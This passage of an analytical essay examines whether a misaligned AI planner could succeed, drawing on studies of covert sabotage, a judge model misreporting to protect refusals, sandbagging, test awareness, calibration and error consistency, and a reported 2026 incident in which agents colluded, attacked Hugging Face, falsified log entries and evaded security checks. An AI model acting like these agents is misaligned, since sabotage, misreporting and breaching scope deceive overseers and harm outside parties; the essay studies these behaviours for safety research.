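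This is the closest of these cases to the planner that critics have in mind. The model considered how people would react and chose the method they were least likely to notice, and its technical work had the intended effect. It did not wait, but the work was due to run that night, so a delay would have meant missing its chance. Its plan failed because one person asked the right questions and it didn't lie in reply, though a more determined planner might have.

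Of the other models, Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. Many of them interfered openly instead. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs, stopping or changing the work without permission and telling the team about it. An agent like this disobeys openly, much as the optimists expect, though perhaps because it sees no reason to hide an action it considers right.

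Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a ranking of the models. They searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and adjusted this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might have failed in a version designed around them. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output included a suspicion that it was being tested. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show that the suspicion affected its behaviour.

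Copies of one model did not always act alike, either. In another scenario, a company founder is hiding from his investors a payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him alter the records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run, it refused to send the misleading notice, and in another it helped at first, then warned the investors against the founder's wishes. Such variation would make it harder for copies of a planner to all wait before acting.

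The same researchers also ran an experiment that has the form of the two-orders test, with a much simpler task than running a shop. They asked a model to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator. The other model had always refused for ethical reasons, so the correct answer was always that it had not obeyed. The researchers changed only what they told the judge its answer would be used for. When they said that a truthful answer would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74% of the time. When they said that a wrong answer would be used that way, it gave the wrong answer only 3% of the time.

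The judge's mistakes therefore came mostly from its preferences and hardly at all from a lack of ability. Several Claude models acknowledged the refusal in their reasoning, then explained why they would report otherwise. Defining obedience more strictly sharply reduced the errors, as did letting the judge decline to answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong answer 27% of the time when it could have declined. Models from other companies made far fewer such errors, although the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. Someone who saw only the answers could easily have taken the errors for carelessness.

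## Experiments on whether models know when they will fail

A planner must foresee a blunder to avoid it. Researchers test this foresight by asking models, before they start a task, how likely they are to succeed.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three such experiments on models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The experiments measured two separate faults, overconfidence and weak discriminatory power.

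### Overconfidence and discriminatory power

A model is overconfident if it predicts success more often than it succeeds. Its discriminatory power is its ability to tell tasks it can do from tasks it can't, whatever its average confidence.

Suppose a model succeeds at tasks A and B and fails at C and D. Beforehand, it put its chances of success at 95% for A, 85% for B, 90% for C and 80% for D. Its average forecast was 87.5% but it solved only half the tasks, so it was overconfident by 37.5 percentage points. To measure discriminatory power, researchers compare every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher forecast. Here, A had a higher forecast than both C and D, while B had a higher forecast than only D, so the success ranked higher in three of the four pairs, or 0.75. This fraction is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which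 is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

Lowering every forecast by 37.5 points would eliminate the model's overconfidence but leave its AUROC at 0.75. A model that forecast 50% for each of these tasks would also have no overconfidence, but its forecasts would be useless for choosing among them.

A contract example shows how each fault reduces earnings. Suppose a contract pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, and a model can solve half of the contracts it is offered. If it accepts everything, it breaks even. If it predicts its failures perfectly, it accepts only the half it can solve and earns $0.50 per contract offered. If it accepts 90% of the solvable contracts and 70% of the rest, it earns $0.10 per contract offered (0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.7).

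*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), a companion post by the same researchers, calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was in roughly this position. If it trusted its own forecasts, it would accept every contract and earn nothing. Correcting for its overconfidence, by accepting only contracts on which it gave itself more than a 97% chance of success, would earn it about $0.10 per contract. Earning the remaining $0.40 would require better discriminatory power.

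### The three experiments

In the first experiment, Barkan and colleagues showed each model 1,140 short Python programming tasks and asked for its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that failing later would be a very serious mistake. They had the model attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning they tended to give higher chances to the tasks they solved than to the ones they failed. Newer and more capable models generally did no better. Among Anthropic's Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and also seemed better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail.

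The second experiment tested decisions rather than forecasts. Each model received nine contracts in a row, on the terms above, and accepted or declined each one. After each accepted contract, it learned whether it had succeeded, and the whole record stayed in its context window. Each contract was either solvable or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences, and the researchers ran a trial for every one.

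GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of them, as a model with perfect foresight would. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was more cautious but no better at telling which contracts it could solve. The caution still raised its profit, because it mostly declined the contracts it was least confident about, and its confidence predicted success somewhat better than chance. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 made similar gains, while Opus 4, a larger Claude model, did worse than every Sonnet. All the models remained overconfident, with average forecasts of success above 50% even though half of the contracts they had seen had failed.

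The models' decisions largely made sense given their mistaken forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for a cut-off forecast above which a model accepts contracts and below which it declines them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They can also be used to calculate how much a model dislikes losing. Suppose a model with no profit yet is indifferent between accepting and declining at a forecast of 80%. If winning a dollar has a value of 1, standing still has a value of 0 and losing a dollar has a value of u, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u = 0. So u is −4, and losing a dollar matters four times as much as winning one. All the models were averse to risk, which explains why a small drop in confidence could make them decline many more contracts.

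The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in which an agent must fix an issue in a software project. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it went on, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as a model got to know the task. GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, was the only model whose overconfidence fell substantially.

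The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, so their AUROC rose at first. It later fell below its starting value because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. Several of these models became much better at telling success from failure when the researchers asked them to reflect on their finished answers. Recognising failure at that stage is useful for code that nobody has used yet, but it is too late for a planner whose coup has already failed.

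### The dangers that poor self-knowledge limits

Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits the risk from several kinds of misaligned behaviour, including sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. For example, an AI might want to score 40%, perhaps to stay under a regulator's threshold. If it believes it can solve 80% of the questions, it will deliberately fail half of those. But if it can really solve only 50%, it will score 25%.

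In the companion post, the researchers calculated what each model would score on the programming tasks if it aimed for GPT-4.1's score. All of them would have scored below Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model tested, which would itself be suspicious. A model that can solve every question would not undershoot in this way, so the researchers recommend tests that include extremely difficult questions.

The contracts are a small-scale version of another danger, an AI acquiring resources. These results are less reassuring, because some models began making better decisions after only a few failures. The researchers also considered attempts to escape human control, and found that an AI with even weak self-knowledge would do better than one choosing its opportunities at random.

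They warn that calibration, the match between forecasts and results, could improve rapidly in future models. One reason, according to the companion post, is that future training data will probably include research showing that models are overconfident. A model trained on this research could discount its own forecasts, as GPT-4.1 would have had to do to earn its $0.10, but the training would not obviously improve its discriminatory power.

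### Newer models and longer tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, and after reviewing the finished repair.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, came closer to testing a planner that picks its own opportunities. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They later removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The table gives average forecasts and results. For the software repairs, it uses the forecasts made after review.

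| Model | Task | Forecast | Success | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repairs | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% | 0.71 | Khaitan and colleagues |

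Sol Ultra solved nine of the 87 remaining conjectures, but its forecasts implied it would solve about 54. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to solve them. It solved four of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance, or 24%, against 7% of the rest. Its list also described as open five conjectures that other people had already settled in published work.

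Some of this overconfidence probably comes from letting the model choose its problems, since those it is most confident about will include many where it has overestimated its chances. An AI choosing among plans against people could be overconfident about the plan it picks for the same reason, even if it is well calibrated in general.

In the software study, confidence fell as the work went on, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw it rise in the Sonnet models. Three quarters of the way through, the average forecast for Opus 4.5 had dropped to 17%, below its true success rate. But it dropped slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so a larger drop did not predict failure. The results may differ because the agent judged its own work in one study and a separate copy judged it in the other. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM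 Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it.

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to look for bugs before giving a forecast. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line repair an 85% chance of working. A bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the information the repair was supposed to add. The repair failed. Across all three models, ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed repairs at least a 70% chance of working, compared with 45% for bug-hunting reviewers. A planner could easily criticise its own plans in this way, and would have more reason to than a coding assistant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered forecasts for good and bad repairs about equally, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

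Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found that small models were more overconfident than a large one on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, and two much smaller models by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Every model was slightly more overconfident on the harder of the two task sets. If overconfidence generally grows with difficulty, a planner applying the waiting rule would overrate a poor chance of success today by more than it overrates a good chance later, and so would tend to act too soon.

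Other results suggest that newer models judge themselves better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about the same as the single human tester's 0.105. Accuracy also rose from 58% to 76%, which tends to lower the score even if a model's self-knowledge stays the same. But calibration improved too, as the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy at that level of confidence fell from 0.169 for Sonnet 4 to 0.069 for Opus 4.6.

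Some models have begun to underrate their own work. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score themselves after rebuilding programs from scratch. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so consistently, while Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Opus 5 still judged its failures poorly. On one very large program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both detected that the work had gone badly but estimated their scores at about 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5% respectively.

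Developers can also train calibration directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model practise household tasks in a text-based simulation and rewarded it for forecasts that matched the outcome. After only 120 rounds of 24 attempts, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate had fallen from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate had not dropped. The model learned to recognise from the start which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling which of several attempts at the same task would work. A planner that has settled on one plan would need this second, harder skill.

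*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports that changes to the software around GPT-5.5 cut the same kind of gap from 0.19 to 0.14 on command-line tasks, although the difference could be due to chance. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep trying to narrow the gap, since an agent that can predict its own failures can hand those tasks to a person.

The late-2025 findings therefore mostly still hold for agents on long or difficult tasks, but not every model is overconfident anymore, and the improvement that Barkan and colleagues saw in Claude models has continued. Most agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking tasks but much too high to take literally. These studies provide little evidence about the latest systems. Only Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested GPT-6 Astra, and they measured its sense of time rather than its ability to predict success.

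### Asking for missing information

An agent that can't judge its own chances may still do well if it looks things up. Language models, for example, have no internal clock. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to estimate that they would need about an hour and a half to rebuild a program. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5. Astra did much better with a clock available. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked it to work for a set period, it finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. When they removed timestamps and other clues from the record of a finished run, Astra's errors in estimating the run's length grew about 2.5 times larger.

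Whether an agent asks a person for a missing fact depends heavily on the model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks with incomplete instructions, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then, an agent may have done a good deal of work based on a wrong guess.

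*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would gain if they received the information they ask for. The success rate would rise by about 15 points when the goal of a task was unclear. Agents do worse when a constraint, meaning a rule they have to respect, is missing than when it is ambiguous, and the answers would shrink that gap by only 0.1 points, to 33.6. The most likely explanation is that agents rarely ask about a rule they don't know exists. A planner would have the same difficulty with, for example, a log it didn't know about.

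Training can make agents ask clarifying questions more often. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that a trained agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly judged whether a question was needed in about 84% of cases, including those with complete instructions, so it wasn't asking every time. A planner with a secret aim could use the same habit to look for missing facts, if it could ask without raising suspicion.

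### Noticing a test

A planner that means to behave well only during tests also has to recognise them. *SayDo* (2026) looked for signs of this recognition in models that control a simulated robot. In episodes with a hazardous task and visible reasoning, the models suspected a test 19% of the time when the task needed a single reply, and 6% of the time when they kept acting as new observations arrived. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images did not look like photographs.

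Suspecting a test did not always make a model careful. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the substance anyway, and poured it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, possibly because the more blatantly dangerous tasks look most like tests. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes overall.

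These rates depend on what models write down, and a model can notice something without mentioning it. Asking the model directly doesn't solve this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the model's answer does not reveal whether it had recognised the test while doing the task, and the question itself may prompt the suspicion. The *SayDo* figures also count only suspicions, and suspecting a test is much easier than checking for one. A deliberate planner would go on to check, but the model that poured the substance did not.

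### How far the results apply to a planner

Most tasks in these experiments involve code or mathematics, where an attempt clearly succeeds or fails and a model can learn the result at once. A planner's forecasts about deceiving people might well be less accurate, since feedback there is slower and vaguer. The contract experiment was probably also easier than real life because Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, which removed the borderline cases. They also reminded the models in the instructions that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

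The stakes were also low: success earned an imaginary dollar and failure cost one. A contract is worth accepting if the chance of success is above c / (r + c), where r is the reward and c is the cost of failure. With both at $1, the bar is 50%. If failure costs $9, the bar is 90%, and a model that still accepted 90% of the solvable contracts and 70% of the others would lose $2.70 per contract. A planner that people would shut down after one failed attempt faces a very high bar. It might be far more careful than any model in these experiments, but GPT-4.1 needed a bar of 97% to make a profit even when 50% would have been enough for a well-calibrated model.

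Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task in its hidden reasoning before giving a forecast. This limits what those experiments show about a planner, which would think before it acted and would probably rehearse where it could. The limitation is less serious than it appears, since reasoning did not help in the third experiment, and several of the 2026 studies found overconfidence in models that reason at length.

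No model in these experiments had a hidden aim. Barkan and colleagues treat stated confidence as sincere, partly because the models' choices matched it. But an AI concealing its abilities could state low confidence and decline contracts to match, and would look just as consistent.

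## Statistical studies of whether errors are random or systematic

A planner that can't foresee a blunder may recover from it by checking its work and trying again. Retrying helps if the planner makes a different mistake each time, but not if it keeps making the same one. Statisticians call the first kind of error variance and the second kind bias.

Suppose a shop's deliveries come on Tuesdays, and two agents book staff to receive them. One agent believes deliveries come on Thursdays and books the wrong day every week. The other knows the right day but mistypes it one week in five, sometimes as Monday and sometimes as Friday. If both reread their bookings, the second agent will catch most of its mistakes, but the first will catch none because Thursday looks correct to it.

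To put numbers on this, score each week as 1 if the booking is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that succeeds with probability p has an average squared error of 1 − p, which splits exactly into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

Here (1 − p)² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. For the careless agent, p is 0.8, so its error of 0.2 consists of 0.04 squared bias and 0.16 variance, and variance makes up 80% of the total. For the misinformed agent, p is 0, so variance makes up none of its error.

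### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how very capable AIs will fail. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 if a model errs the same way every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in summer 2025, and used the Qwen3 family to compare models of different sizes. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training goals. In most experiments, each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the split based on log probabilities, but the squared version gave similar results.

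Their most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Larger reasoning budgets had a smaller effect, making most models' errors slightly more consistent.

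Among the Qwen3 models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, tiny models were trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

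Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They recommend more research on reward hacking, in which an AI earns high scores in ways its developers didn't intend.

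If these studies are right, they give the optimists some support, because an AI that drifts away from its own plan is bad at conspiring. It could still cause a great deal of harm.

### What scattered errors say about aims

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20, half of it from variance, and its successor has an error of 0.01, nine tenths of it from variance. The successor is more "incoherent", but its variance has fallen from 0.10 to 0.009, and it would be far better at carrying out a long plan. The LessWrong writer RobertM makes this objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* and asks why anybody should feel reassured by a model with very little variance and even less bias.

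One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, apologised for the blog post, which the team revised, but defended the paper. He would much prefer a model whose errors are nearly all variance, because any goal it pursued against its training would probably differ between copies and change over time. Such differences would make it hard for copies of a planner to wait together or keep a shared secret.

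RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. This is true of a schemer that is acting on its aim, but one that is waiting for an opportunity would answer benchmark questions as well as it could. Its remaining errors would be unintentional, and if they were scattered, the schemer would look like a hot mess.

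Bias isn't necessarily a sign of a bad aim either. In the bowl experiment, as RobertM points out, the smallest models failed consistently because they couldn't follow the path. Similarly, the agent that books staff for Thursdays isn't trying to harm the shop. Variance can also be deliberate. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could score as highly incoherent. A planner that varied its methods to avoid leaving a pattern would also score as more incoherent.

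David Johnston, who defended the paper in the same discussion, argued that the measure is still informative. If AIs became very good at achieving goals before acquiring the right ones, their failures should be consistent, because a capable system with a wrong goal would usually choose the same best move. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence against this scenario. He thought the results could fairly be summarized as "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That seems about right, since almost none of the questions gave the models a reason to scheme.

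Even the finding that longer attempts give more scattered answers has more than one explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one would. The extra scatter would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering.

*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates agents that lose track of information they had, agents that fail to look up information they could get with one tool call, and agents that know everything relevant and still choose badly. The post predicts that lost information causes most of the variation in errors on long tasks. Researchers could test this by restoring the information just before the decision and checking whether the mistake disappears, but the post reports no such test. The prediction matters here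 because a planner could reduce this kind of error by keeping better notes.

### Repeated runs of newer agents

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the Hot Mess study on 2026 models, but several teams have run agents more than once on the same tasks to find out how reliable a single score is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs by coding agents and found that results varied even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words.

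In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results changed between runs on 18% of tasks for one of OpenAI's models and 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. In a larger set of 87 tasks, each tried five times, Sonnet passed 12 every time, passed another 12 only some of the time, and failed the other 63 every time, so most of its failures were repeatable.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in these studies, had a steady overall score. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) had it carry out 50 desktop computer tasks five times each, and it scored 90.8% on average, give or take 1.8 points. A steady average doesn't show whether the same tasks failed every time, because a new failure on one task can offset a new success on another.

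Astra was also working at a low reasoning setting, on tasks that took it about 90 seconds on average. Longer tasks leave more room for results to vary between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications, where the effects of an early difference can build up. On an expense claim task, one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a different model scored 0.10 in all three runs.

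A pass-or-fail score also can't show whether an agent failed the same way each time. If an agent failed a task five times for five different reasons, the formula above would still count its error as pure bias. Some repeatable failures may therefore be different mistakes on a task that is too hard, and others may be grading errors.

### Mistakes that models share

Combining several answers is a standard way to reduce random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but the bias stayed the same. They add that an agent acting in the world often can't combine several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

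Different models make many of the same mistakes, so comparing their answers can miss a shared false belief. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them.

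Other subjects show less agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in one collection of benchmark results and 60% in another, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more often. Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options look plausible, which *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to adjust for question by question. But a second model is still no use as a check on questions where every model picks the same wrong answer.

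The models' confidence doesn't reveal these errors either. On 46 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the sample was too small to establish how often this happens.

*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) sorted 8,230 answers to questions about images by type of failure. When a model lacked knowledge, its reasoning was about as long as in correct answers and usually went wrong early. Logic errors came late, in much longer chains of reasoning. The paper conjectures that extra reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge. That is plausible for a model working from memory, but an agent with a search tool can look the fact up if it suspects something is missing.

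An agent often has no reason to suspect that it has made an error. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes an agent that sets up simulations of materials. In a task on the movement of lithium ions, all five runs contained errors that produced plausible but wrong results. In a task on depositing copper, the only two errors would have crashed the simulation, so the agent could have noticed them and recovered.

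### A plan with fifty steps

Suppose a careful planner gets each step of a 50-step plan right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the plan. The plan succeeds 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If the planner checks every step and fixes 80% of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the plan succeeds 82% of the time (0.996⁵⁰).

Now suppose three of the steps also rest on beliefs about the world, each wrong 30% of the time. The planner's checks rely on the same beliefs, so they don't catch these errors. All three beliefs are true only 34% of the time (0.7³), so the plan's chance of success falls to about 28%. The table also shows the results without checks and with a second round of checking, which again catches 80% of the remaining slips.

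| Checks on each step | Slips only | Slips and three doubtful beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12% |
| One | 82% | 28% |
| Two | 96% | 33% |

The planner's chance of success can't exceed 34%, however many checks of this kind it adds. Verifying the beliefs themselves works much better. With one round of checks, confirming or correcting one of the three beliefs from a reliable outside source raises the chance from 28% to 40%, and doing so for all three returns it to 82%. But the planner has to know which of its many beliefs to doubt, and the overconfidence that experimenters found on ordinary tasks would make this harder.

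Extra copies are a poor substitute for verification. If ten copies with independent beliefs each tried the plan, at least one would succeed 96% of the time, but if all ten shared the same beliefs, that chance would be at most 34%. Both figures assume that one copy's failure doesn't expose the rest, so they overstate the chances of a planner that needs secrecy.

Slips, such as mistyping a number or losing track of an order, are therefore poor evidence of how a careful planner would fail. It could remove most of them with checks that take little effort. They remain a danger in steps it can't undo, such as telling an accomplice the wrong story.

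Shared knowledge gaps that the planner doesn't suspect are much more likely to carry over. The shop agent's invented payment account is a borderline case, because the missing money would soon have alerted a thief. A false belief about which actions the operators log might produce no warning until people intervened. Developers can look for such gaps by testing cooperative copies of the same model. If a thousand copies make the same mistake about their situation, a misaligned copy would probably make it too, at least until something prompted it to check.

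## Incidents in which agents acted against instructions

In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents acted for days on a shared false belief about what the grader of a test would read. They were trying hard, and many wanted to hide what they had done, which answers part of the critics' second objection, that the agents observed so far were neither trying hard nor hiding anything. Other incidents of 2025 and 2026 varied a good deal in what the agents misunderstood, what they hid and how long people took to notice.

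### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it broke in, and its instructions say that any other method counts as a failure. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and on 7 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents on the test. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model.

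OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

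The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned them full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents spent days looking for a way to fool the supposed grader, and most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that grader worked. In its own account, OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions.

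The agents could not easily discover their mistake, because an agent's run ends when it submits its answer and it never learns its score. Some agents that were nearly out of budget agreed to run experiments that might ruin their own attempts so that the others could learn about the scoring. A few sent back fragments, but as far as the investigators could trace, no agent learned that the transcript check was imaginary. Comparing notes didn't help either, since the belief came from a paper that they all relied on. This is what we would expect if extra copies of an agent are a poor substitute for an outside source.

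The false belief also made the agents much easier to notice. If they had known how OpenAI scored the test, they could have cheated on the first night without involving another company. Better situational knowledge would have prevented the attack but not the cheating.

Some agents mistakenly thought that Hugging Face might host the grader or the software they were supposed to break into, and the investigators could not work out why. Others wrongly predicted, from very little data, when their machines would next reset. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, one noted only that a login had stopped working and told the others. Another, which had lost access to a service, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A misaligned planner ought to treat a sudden loss of access as a sign that people may have discovered what it is doing.

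### What the agents knew and what they hid

In the transcripts, one agent reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another overreached when it acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. These transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

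A few agents held back. One identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to a dataset because this would mean manipulating a person, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

The agents' concealment was aimed mostly at the imaginary grader. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that an agent falsified, though all those the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the two accounts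 refer to different records.

Agents concealed things from people less often and more crudely. Some attached dull, misleading descriptions to malicious files that they sent to Hugging Face, and many looked for ways around automatic security checks that blocked their next step. They wrote openly about this in their reasoning, which OpenAI could read. They seemed to assume that the grader would look at their actions and ignore their reasoning, and the investigators are not sure why.

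None of the many copies involved reported the others to a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. titotal hopes that friendly AIs would help people against hostile ones. The dissenting copies offered no protection in this case, though OpenAI hadn't told them to report anything or given them an obvious way to do so.

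These findings rely on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run some of the attacking agents, because the investigators had far more material than they could read in six days. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

### Who noticed, and when

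Hugging Face cut the agents off two days after they got into its systems, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved only on 20 July, while following up an alert about agents inside its systems.

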